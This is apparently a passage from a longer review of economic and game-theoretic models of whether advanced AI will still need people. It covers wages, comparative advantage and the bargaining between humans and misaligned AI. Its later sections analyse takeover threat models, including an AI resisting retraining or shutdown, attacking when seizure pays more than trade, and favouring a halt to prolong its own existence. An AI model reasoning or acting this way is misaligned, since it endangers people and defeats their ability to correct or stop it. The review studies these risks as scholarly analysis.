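In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day do every task better than people, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. He argues that AI needs computing power and people do not. However much computing power the world builds, the amount at any moment is finite, so somebody has to choose how to use it. In his example, a certain amount of computation could produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's work for an hour, while a human doctor would produce $200. If the same computation could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less. The human doctor therefore treats the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in that job.

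Readers told Smith that AI would soon be too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that abundant AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the cost of diverting AI from its best uses rises without limit.

This seems too optimistic. The cost of sending one more AI system to the clinic depends on the *least* valuable job that AI is still doing elsewhere. While there are few AI systems, each one that sees patients leaves important engineering undone. Once there are billions, the engineering firms have all they can use, and the other work available to the next system is worth much less. For c to stay high, valuable new uses have to appear as fast as new AI systems do.

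The supply of AI time is growing quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in reports collected on its *Economic impact of AI* page, that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions based on more efficient open models. It also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a slower rate, with costs falling fourfold each year, and calculates that work costing $1 billion in computation today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. It adds that more advanced systems may each need much more computation, and that developers may use a large part of the new supply for research. Either would keep AI time scarcer than the trend suggests.

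A May 2026 article on the economics website Econlib restates Smith's case and concedes that cheap enough computation would pull wages down. It then argues that the cost of computation must fall more slowly in future, because the features on today's chips are only about 140 times as wide as a carbon atom. But making features 140 times narrower would fit about 20,000 times as many transistors on a flat chip, since the number grows with the square of the reduction in width. Much of the recent fall in cost has also come from better software, which isn't limited by the size of atoms.

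### Overheads and quality

The blogger Steve Newman (2024) objected in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that Smith's model leaves out most of the difficulties of employing someone. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. A human surgeon may lose a patient whom an AI would have saved, and a human driver may wreck a van. Jobs might also change too fast for people to retrain.

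If explaining, checking and correcting a person's work costs an extra v per hour, the wage ceiling becomes c × h/a − v. With c at $5,000, an overhead of $20 lowers the ceiling from $200 to $180. With c at $1, the restaurant owner has no reason to hire the person at any wage if the overhead exceeds 4 cents, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in cooking. One of Newman's readers replied that people would find work anyway because AI time would be astronomically expensive. That may be true, but the reply depends on the same doubtful assumption about c.

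*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a series of steps and shows that the cheapest arrangement can give a step to AI even where people have the comparative advantage, if AI also does the steps on either side. For suitable neighbouring steps, this remains true however large the human advantage is. For example, if a machine washes vegetables before they are chopped and fries them afterwards, it may be cheapest for the machine to chop them too, even if a cook has the comparative advantage in chopping.

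### The resources people use

Eliezer Yudkowsky's more basic objection would hold even if AI time stayed valuable. He accepts Ricardo's theorem but denies that it makes anyone's labour worth more than the resources they live on. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He also will not pay $77 for a biscuit he can buy for less elsewhere, even if it is worth that much to him. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence that could use all the sunlight would let some of it fall on Earth only if people could do more with it, by the AI's own standards, than the AI could.

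In the worked example, the person cooks 16 meals in an eight-hour day, which saves the AI 32 designs. Suppose the AI could use the land and energy that support the person for that day to make 1,000 designs. As Ricardo showed, the AI does better by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but it would do far better still by having the land and energy. This can harm the person without anyone using force, because a data-centre company that can pay rent worth 1,000 designs a day will outbid a cook who can earn the value of at most 32.

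Ricardo's theorem compares trade with self-sufficiency, so it starts from two parties who could each manage alone. To promise people a secure living by trading with AI, it needs several conditions:

- People own themselves and their resources, and can refuse to trade. An AI system strong enough to seize what it wants would break this condition.
- Nobody can turn the resources that support one party into more of the other. Portugal could not convert English farmland into extra Portuguese workers, but a company can build a data centre on a farm.
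- Handing over work costs little.
- The product is equally good whoever makes it.
- Workers can move to the task they do relatively best as quickly as that task changes.

Smith had already acknowledged the second condition. He said AI owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food, although he expected governments to prevent this. He also thought energy would not be the only limit on AI, because chip factories were becoming so expensive. Newman replied that if the argument relies on governments stepping in, it is no longer an argument from economics.

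Newman then asked Smith, in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, why someone who cared only about growth would feed inefficient workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith compared this to the textbook case in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves. They eventually agreed that people will have plenty of work if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, and that a legal limit on energy for data centres would work as well as a natural one. Without such a limit, governments could share out the wealth.

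When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he wrote in a new introduction that readers could take it as support for some sort of limit on data centres. This comes close to premise 4, since scarce AI time keeps c high and people worth hiring. But Smith would limit the amount of AI rather than its capability, to keep land and energy affordable. He doesn't claim that people would be in danger once nobody needed them.

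### When computers can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models what happens to wages after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with computers. In his model, the amount of work done on any task is the human labour spent on it plus the labour that computers replace. The computation needed to replace a unit of labour varies by task, but Restrepo assumes that it is finite for every task, including therapy and physical work, and that the supply of computation grows without end.

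He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or the arts, which doesn't have to. He proves that AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that any bottleneck task will be left to people, because the number of people is limited. If AI made only designs and people did all the cooking, a growing supply of AI would add designs but no meals, so AI has to cook as well. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theorem doesn't require both sides to specialise, and that a large country trading with a small one may produce both goods and set their relative price. The small country then gets the best possible terms. In the example, the cook would receive two designs per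 meal, the top of the range, though a design might by then be worth very little.

Once AI has taken on the bottlenecks, the contributions of people and computers add together instead of multiplying each other. Total output approaches the value of a unit of computation times all the computation in the economy, where each worker counts as the amount of computation needed to replace them, plus the contribution of the remaining supplementary work. The wage ceiling for a worker is the value of a unit of computation times the amount needed to replace that worker in the task hardest for computers. People who work alongside AI earn the ceiling, while people doing supplementary work that AI has not taken over earn less, since firms would automate the work if it cost more.

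The results partly support both sides of the dispute over c. The value of computation settles at a constant above zero, so wages do not vanish, but they do not rise with the economy either, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total. In an extension where AI also does research, improving technology multiplies the whole sum, which implies that wages keep rising while labour's share still falls towards zero.

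Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. The proof assumes that computation and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also need land and energy, they have to bid for them against the AI economy, and the guarantee fails. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help to expand those supplies, but Yudkowsky would disagree.

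The observation in Restrepo's title matters more to the halt argument than the high wages do. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed". If the cook in the worked example went on strike, the restaurant would need 2.4 minutes of AI time to replace each hour of the cook's work, whether those minutes were worth $200 or 4 cents. People could therefore be well paid and still have almost no leverage, so the institutional version of the argument would be largely unaffected even if Smith were completely right.

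*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) tests how much the model's results depend on the assumption that computers can do everything. Perception and movement, which people find easy, often take far more computation than mathematics. The paper shows that people can keep physical bottleneck work for a long time if replacing them takes enough computation, and permanently if the supply of computation is limited or some tasks remain impossible for computers. Labour then keeps a positive share of income. A halt to AI development would try to create roughly these conditions by law.

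### The race between automation and investment

In Restrepo's model, the size of the disruption during the transition to AGI depends on what limits AI progress. Wages adjust gradually if the limit is computation, but if it is software, a worker's pay can drop suddenly once AI can do the last task they were needed for.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the timing in more detail. They rank tasks by the computation needed to perform them and let AI move up the ranking at a steady exponential pace. The economy needs some of every task, so plentiful output from automated tasks raises the value of those that only people can do. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. With capital and labour measured in comparable units, labour stays scarce until the automated share of tasks reaches capital ÷ (capital + labour). After that,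 an hour of work earns no more than the capital that could replace it.

The fall can be abrupt. When capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, total wages rise ever faster until AI can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then start to fall at around 83 per cent and lose about 85 per cent of their value. An economist who examined wages shortly before the peak would have seen nothing wrong. They simulated four scenarios:

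| Scenario | How fast AI takes over tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before AI can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
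| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Wages recover in the last scenario because, as capital accumulates, the tasks that only people can do become valuable again. The equations imply that stopping automation at any point before the last task is automated would have the same effect, provided that investment remained profitable and no fixed resource ran short. This is the best support for premise 4 in any of these models, although halting advances in AI capability would not by itself stop firms from automating more tasks with the AI they already have.

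The model also gives a reason to prefer slowing automation to stopping it. In the version where tasks never run out, automation raises wages if investment can keep pace. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, long-run wages grow fastest when AI takes over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and do not grow at either zero or 18 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the general pattern does not depend on them. In the AGI scenarios, slowing automation could bring workers significant gains but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages rising even when AI could do everything.

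Korinek and Suh assume that a single representative household owns all the capital and does all the work. When wages collapse, that household receives the lost income as a return on capital and consumes more than before. The model therefore cannot show what happens to people who own no capital. In an extension where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever-higher wages while automation devalues the work of the majority.

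The outlook for workers is worse if the model includes a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals or land. If that resource receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. An endless list of tasks that only people can do no longer protects workers, because the shortage of the resource limits the investment that would have made their work valuable.

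### Wages below subsistence

Fixed resources are central to the most pessimistic forecast. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) puts the chance of this happening at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses informed by a model, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human service.

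Barnett uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which output is the product of the level of technology, labour raised to one power, and capital raised to another. He treats AGI as additional labour. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), also by Korinek, likewise adds machines and human workers into a single total. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. If the powers are 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, and AI multiplies the workforce by 100 while capital such as factories and railways stays fixed, the wage falls by 84 per cent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage returns to its original level.

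If land matters too, so that the powers on labour and capital are 0.6 and 0.3, and nobody can make more land, then multiplying both labour and capital by 100 lowers the wage by 37 per cent. Technology has to improve by almost 60 per cent to make up for this. Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough for many years after AGI, but he doubts that it can do so for ever, since growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. Once technology stops improving, adding more AI lowers wages.

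Before the Industrial Revolution, wages in crowded farming societies tended to fall to subsistence but not stay below it, because hunger reduced the number of workers. AI would remove that floor. The lowest sustainable wage would be the cost of running an AI system, which needs no food, doesn't tire, and could do more work than a person with the same energy. Barnett stresses that this is compatible with comparative advantage. *Why I'm worried about job loss* agrees that the theory shows people will stay valuable in some arrangement, but the theory doesn't determine their wages or the number of jobs.

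The argument is sound if land and energy remain scarce and essential, and AI keeps multiplying until land and energy limit production. The 20-year estimate is much weaker than the 100-year one because it depends on AI outgrowing railways, factories and everything else that makes labour productive before better technology compensates. The production function doesn't determine which will happen first.

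### People as checkers

The models so far leave out the work of checking AI's output. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think somebody has to do this before the output is useful, and that it will become the bottleneck. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computation and knowledge accumulate, with the cost of verifying the result, which takes human time and experience. As the gap widens, people become the final checkers, who decide what AI agents should do, confirm that the agents did it, and take responsibility if something goes wrong.

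Firms can safely hand over to AI the tasks that are cheap to automate and cheap to check. The dangerous tasks are those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, such as a long engineering project whose faults would show up only after years. Using AI to check AI doesn't solve the problem, because both systems may miss the same faults.

Catalini and colleagues do not expect human checking to last on its own. Firms that automate junior work stop training the people who would have become expert checkers, and senior staff turn their knowledge into data that trains their replacements. The larger problem is that a firm can profit by skipping the check, since it keeps the gains while others bear most of the risk. Society may therefore badly need human checkers even when no employer wants to pay for them. Whether this need protects anyone depends on rules that make firms liable for what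 their agents do, so the paper recommends such rules.

Halting AI development would probably protect only a minority of people. One paper describes firms in which a shrinking layer of people approves the work of many machines. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result for coordination. In its illustration, ten people are good at production for every one who is good at coordinating. As AI becomes more competent, the coordinators move into teams of AI workers and keep their jobs, while the producers leave employment. Both groups' wages fall as this happens.

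### Who owns the AI

We can't infer from any of these results how well people would live, because people can receive income from sources other than work. Restrepo expects nearly all income to go to the owners of computing power, and suggests taxing that income to fund a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource. Smith assumes that people own the AI and worries about extreme inequality among them. In Catalini and colleagues' account, income shifts towards those who own reliable data or can insure AI's work.

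Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, go furthest in arguing that people can prosper without wages. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible. They accept that wages will probably collapse, but expect most people to be much better off, living on investments and government transfers. Rich countries already spend between 15 and 35 per cent of output on social programmes, a share that has risen for a century. They calculate that if full automation multiplied output by ten and American tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

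This argument directly challenges premise 1 by describing people who live well although nobody needs their work. Its example is Qatar, where citizens make up about 6 per cent of the workforce and enjoy generous pensions and early retirement, while migrants do most of the work. The citizens can live this way only because they have a legal claim on the country's wealth. The migrants, whose labour the economy needs, are not eligible for most of those benefits.

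Barnett and colleagues expect democracies to keep sharing wealth because the rich have never managed to stop them. But voters in those democracies have also been workers and taxpayers, and the institutional version of the halt argument holds that this is why governments listened to them. Economists cannot tell from a production function whether this explanation is right, and models built on one assume that property rights will hold. Smith does not entirely share that assumption. One of his remaining worries is that AI will one day successfully demand to own its means of production, after which its profits would no longer belong to people.

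## Models of conflict between people and AI

The economic models assume that an AI system has to pay for people's labour or land, but a strong enough system could take what it wants without paying. The direct version of the halt argument depends on whether it would, because in that version people are safe only while the AI gains more by dealing with them than by robbing or killing them.

Salib and Goldstein study this choice for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people do not want it to pursue. They assume that the AI can also plan ahead and anticipate how people will react, and they distinguish three levels of power:

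- *Low-power AI* is weak enough for people to control reliably, however much its goals conflict with theirs. Salib and Goldstein put current systems at this level, because their owners can switch them off.
- *Moderate-power AI* has some chance of escaping human control, but an open conflict could cost it a great deal.
- *High-power AI* could reliably overpower humanity.

They concentrate on moderate-power AI because they think the law can change how it behaves. People do not need to bargain with a system they can switch off, and they write that if the first candidates for legal rights are already high-power, "We are dead either way." Moderate power covers a wide range, and even an AI much more intelligent than any person could fall within it if the AI would lose a lot in a war or could gain from trade.

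### Why both sides might attack

Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by only 40 per cent, the company would do better with a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the company has a strong incentive to retrain the first system or switch it off. Either would prevent the system from achieving its goals, which gives it a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and the government will take the company's side. Each side also has a reason to disable the other permanently, since a limited attack would invite retaliation.

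Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game between two players, people and AI, with illustrative payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. So attacking is better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

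Only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order depends on assumptions that could be wrong. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking is better than defending, and that the winner would control everything that survives. They acknowledge that a different game might describe the situation better. They also treat all AI systems as one player, which leaves out the possibility that some would side with people.

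Threats of punishment would not help, because the AI already expects people to destroy it if they can. Salib and Goldstein also reject a simple right not to be deleted. Such a right prevents conflict only for some payoffs. It fails, for example, if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would also doubt that people would keep respecting a right that costs them money.

### Contracts and repeated trade

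Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A contract in which each side promised not to attack would not work, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time.

In their example, each side gains 3 from a completed trade, while a successful attack gains the attacker 5,000. The two sides can fight only once but can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, so both do better by staying at peace.

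This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that without this assumption, the AI would generally just need more trades, but this holds only for a very patient AI. If the AI values each trade at δ times the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. An AI that trades once a day and discounts the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would still gain by attacking. A daily chance of about 1 in 1,700 that its owner will switch it off would have the same effect. So the rights would have to make the AI confident that it will survive, as well as let it trade.

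Even when trade is worth more than war, either side would do best to attack if it expected the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights before AI is dangerous, to show that people intend to trade.

They also cite evidence that commerce reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but neither group in these studies expected that it would soon be able to do all of the other's work itself.

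In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a June 2025 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Salib whether reputation could replace contracts. Most people never sue a shop, and shops mostly behave well because they want to keep their customers. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal, but said it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that it also needs legal backing. If an AI earned money today, its owner could empty the account, and the law would treat the money as the owner's.

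Filan's next, more serious objection was that engineers can probably improve AI systems faster than anyone can improve people, so both sides may foresee a day when AI is strong enough to take everything. People would then want to strike before that day, the AI would want to strike before people did, and the war would start now. Salib said that Filan should be "medium worried" about this and conceded that the reasoning holds if both sides can predict that trade will stop being worthwhile in the near future.

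Superior strength does not always lead to conquest. Salib pointed out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources against little military resistance, but buys its coffee instead, because even an easy war causes some losses, while trade remains profitable. But many Americans would also object to such a war on moral grounds, and a misaligned AI might have no such objections.

Salib also accepted that both sides have to believe trade *might* continue indefinitely. Peace could therefore depend on nobody knowing when people will stop being useful, and a reliable forecast of that date could start the conflict.

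### When trade beats seizure

A simple inequality captures the condition behind this argument, although Salib and Goldstein do not write it down. A self-interested AI does better by trading with people than by attacking them while

T + K ≥ R

T is the value to the AI of future trade with people, K is the harm it would suffer in a conflict (including the risk of defeat), and R is the value of what it could seize. If the AI attacks, it gains R but suffers K and also loses T, because the people it would have traded with are dead or no longer willing to trade.

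Suppose people save an AI $60 billion a year by repairing its data centres and making its chips. Over ten years, without discounting, this saving (T) is $600 billion. A conflict would cost the AI a further $400 billion (K), and it could seize land, power stations and computers worth $900 billion to it. T + K is $1,000 billion, which is more than the AI could seize, so it leaves people alone.

Some years later, robots do nearly all of the repairs and manufacturing. Human work now saves the AI only $5 billion a year, so T has fallen to $50 billion. The AI has better weapons and keeps copies of itself in many places, so K is also down to $50 billion. Its robots can use farms and cities for their own purposes, which has raised R to $1,500 billion. T + K is only $100 billion, so the AI would gain $1,400 billion by attacking.

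Greater capability would tend to move all three quantities in these directions, but Salib and Goldstein give a reason T might rise instead. They imagine an AI whose main goal is to discover prime numbers. As it gets better at this, it loses more by using a chip to steer a maintenance robot instead, so it would pay a person more to maintain the servers.

The same improvement would also make seizure more attractive. If the AI finds twice as many primes with each chip, the computing time people save for it doubles in value, but so do the computers it could take from them. Doubling T, K and R together leaves the inequality unchanged. Improvements in particular abilities are more dangerous. Getting better at repairing hardware lowers T, and getting better at fighting lowers K. This is a reason to limit those abilities rather than AI capability as a whole.

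Salib and Goldstein similarly suggest that AI systems should have a duty, as a condition of having rights, not to improve themselves without human oversight. The law could also forbid AI systems to improve at certain tasks that they value and that people still do better. Salib and Goldstein accept that this would deprive people of some of the benefits of trade. This restriction is the closest of their proposals to premise 4, the claim that a halt at the right point would keep people needed.

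They think T could last longer than most people expect. Training data for some tasks may be hard to get, and robots may be worse than people at handling delicate objects. AI trained on human writing might even prefer human work for its own sake, though they call this speculative. Once AI is better than people at every task, T would depend on comparative advantage.

Filan, like Barnett and Newman, doubted that this would be enough, because wages could fall below subsistence and people could be too hard to instruct, even for a job like sweeping around a server rack. Salib agreed that either problem could arise and said researchers should find out how likely each is.

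The inequality can hold even when T is zero, so Salib and Goldstein concede too much when they say their scheme fails once people have nothing to offer. In the first example, the AI would have no reason to attack people who were useless to it if a conflict cost it $900 billion or more. Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to raise K, such as an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacked.

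People could therefore be safe without being useful, if they remained dangerous. This weakens premise 1, that the strong treat people well only while they need something from them. It also means a halt could protect people by preserving their ability to fight back, even if it did not save their jobs.

### A superintelligence that takes what it wants

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about the very powerful AI that Salib and Goldstein think the law cannot influence. In his model, a superintelligence that cares nothing for people wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson gradually weakens the human position:

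1. Governments can punish theft. The AI buys the zinc, provided that punishing it would cost people less than putting up with the theft.
2. The AI is too strong to punish, but it has rivals. It takes only some of the zinc, because people would otherwise move their production to the territory of a less greedy AI.
3. There is only one such AI and nowhere to go. It still takes only some of the zinc, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more.
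4. The AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People produce just enough to live on, so there is little to steal, and the AI pays in advance for more.

In the second and third cases, the AI has to be patient. Let G be what it gets by grabbing everything in the first year, M the moderate amount it could take every year, and L the smaller amount left for it in each year after a grab. If it values next year's zinc at δ times this year's, it holds back when

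δ(G − L) ≥ G − M

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by holding back. With G = 100, M = 40 and L = 10, the AI holds back if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, people cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

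The result also depends on people having a comparative advantage in producing zinc, so that the AI gets less zinc after it ruins them. Thompson supports this assumption mainly in a footnote. If the AI could instead replace people with robots and mine 50 a year, L would be greater than M, and δ would have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible for an AI that prefers its zinc sooner. A more patient AI would then be worse for people, because it would put more value on owning the mines for ever. The model therefore supports the direct version of the halt argument more than its optimistic conclusion suggests, since people survive in it largely because the AI cannot replace them.

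The fourth case also has a weakness, because people can demand payment in advance only if the AI cannot force them to work. Thompson considers enslavement separately and argues that a patient owner would feed, treat and educate its slaves if that made them more productive. People would then still be useful to the AI, but they would hardly be safe.

He also considers a self-sufficient AI, one that could supply its own chips, power and repairs without human work. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might cause great harm as a side effect, for example through pollution, and that people could pay it to stop. He does not say what they would pay with, and payment would not work if the AI wanted nothing from people. The AI might also still want their land even if it did not need their labour.

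### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

When T + K is less than R, people could still try to avoid conflict by offering the AI concessions. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines this possibility with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why countries usually settle disputes without fighting.

Two sides dispute a fixed stock of resources. The first would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. The first side can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and the second (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so the two sides would have an extra d to share if they didn't fight. If each has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, each expects 40 per cent from war, and both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each side more than that.

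A deal that avoids war may still be bad for people. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed 1 per cent of the resources, it would demand at least 98 per cent of them. People would keep between 1 and 2 per cent, and might not be able to live on it.

Goldstein thinks people and AI are unusually likely to miss available deals, partly because they may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose the AI puts its chances of winning at 70 per cent, people put theirs at 60 per cent, and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. The AI will not accept less than 56 per cent of the resources and people will not accept less than 48 per cent, which adds up to 104 per cent.

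People and AI are likely to disagree about who would win a war because they have never fought one, and nobody can infer an AI's chance of victory from its scores on capability tests. People may also refuse to believe that a machine they think of as a tool could beat them. Each side also has an incentive to bluff, and bluffs are harder to detect when each side knows so little about the other's strength.

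Goldstein's other main concern is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. This can happen when one side is growing stronger, because it will be able to demand better terms later. The declining side may start a war while it can still win. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing strength.

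AI could grow stronger much faster than any country has. Its capabilities rise as developers add data and computation, sometimes in sudden jumps, and it may learn to improve itself. Some of the deals that people and AI would most want would also change the balance of power between them. An AI that accepts an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and one that people allow to improve itself would be stronger.

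A war between people and AI might also be hard to limit. Countries at war often spare each other's cities or avoid certain weapons because each has something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities to lose, and its data centres may be in human cities.

### Whether a halt would make a deal easier

Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capability grows and preventing AI from improving AI, to reduce the danger from shifts in power. He wants people and AI to be able to trust a deal whether or not people's work still has value, while the halt argument aims to keep people useful to AI.

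Suppose that, over two years, people and an AI dispute resources that yield 100 a year, and a war would reduce the yield to 90. The AI would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and 90 per cent next year. Whoever wins a war this year keeps everything in both years.

If people attack now, they can expect 70 per cent of 90 each year, or 126 over the two years. If they wait, the AI can expect 81 from a war next year, so it will leave them at most 19 that year. Even if it gave them all 100 this year, they would have only 119. They therefore attack, although both sides would prefer a reliable agreement that gave people 68 a year and the AI 32.

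If a halt kept the AI's chance of winning at 30 per cent, people could make that agreement without fearing that the AI would break it next year. Over the two years, people would receive 136, compared with 126 from war, and the AI would receive 64, compared with 54. The AI would lose the much larger share it might have had next year, but it would still have no reason to attack.

This changes if people use the halt to weaken the AI. Suppose that a year of research on monitoring and off-switches would cut its chance of winning to 5 per cent. The AI could then get at most 14.5 next year, for a total of 46.5 with this year's 32. It attacks today because doing so is worth 54 to it. People could prevent the attack by giving the AI about 40 this year, but only if they realised they needed to.

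Most advocates of a pause want to use the time for this kind of research. A halt meant only to keep people useful gives an AI less reason to attack, because it does not have to reduce the AI's power. If the halt were also used for the research, an AI strong enough to have a real chance of winning would have a reason to attack before the research succeeded. This is an argument for halting while AI is still too weak for an attack to succeed.

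How an AI would view a halt also depends on what it expects to happen without one. Companies replace old models with new ones, so an AI that expected its successor to have different goals might favor a halt because it could then last longer. It would oppose a halt if it hoped to improve itself or expected the next model to carry on its work.

A halt alone would not give the AI a share worth keeping. Its owner could still retrain it or switch it off, so both sides could remain in the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein start from. A ban on training stronger models would not necessarily keep the balance of power steady either, because existing systems could still gain chips, money and robots. Granting AIs rights without limiting their growth would also leave a risk of conflict. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a moderate-power AI could use its earnings to become high-power and then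 attack with a much better chance of success. A halt and AI rights therefore work better together than separately.

When Filan asked about the long run, Salib suggested that the first AI systems to receive rights might have to accept rules that slow AI progress without stopping it. Whether they would agree depends on how they weigh a smaller but safer gain against a gamble on winning everything.

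Slowing progress might be enough to solve the commitment problem. Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rational opponents may be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power, even where a sudden one would lead to war. In the two-year example, people would have no need to attack if the AI's chance of winning rose only from 30 to 40 per cent. But slower progress would only delay the loss of T. Keeping people useful would require stopping progress in the abilities that replace them.

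## Reasons given why an advanced AI would need people

If robots could repair data centres and make chips, an AI system would lose its most obvious reason to trade with people. Several authors think it might still want to learn from people, hear views unlike its own, keep people as a backup in case its machines fail, or leave some tasks to human partners. Most of these authors want to reassure readers about AI and do not call for a halt. People would stay useful without a halt if one of these reasons held at every level of AI capability. If a reason holds only up to a certain level, a halt that relied on it would have to come before AI reached that level.

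### Information

Fortune (2023) reported Elon Musk's theory that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", because people are probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk repeated that people are more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that people are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that killing everyone would free up only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, while the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity".

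Tom Dekan's essay *AI Needs Us?* argues on technical grounds that no model of people could replace them. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the sequence itself, since fewer than one sequence in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. Dekan thinks a human life may be like the coin tosses. He also thinks human society may be computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would therefore have to keep people and watch them.

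One reader objected that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so the same AI should turn people into computers to do that. Dekan answered that it would prefer to study something more complex. But Kolmogorov complexity cannot explain a preference for people, because random noise is as complex as data can be and takes almost no effort to produce. The AI would have to prefer something between order and noise, and people would have to be the best source of it.

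Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed building AI that looks for simple explanations of everything it observes. He expected it to protect people because they produce science and art. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes Yudkowsky's reply to him at a conference in 2009. Yudkowsky argued that the AI could build devices that generate complicated data from a simple starting number and then reveal the number. This would give it puzzles with simple solutions far faster than people could.

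Schmidhuber wrote in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* in 2017 that life will interest some AIs, at least until they understand it completely, but that most will care more about the opportunities in space.

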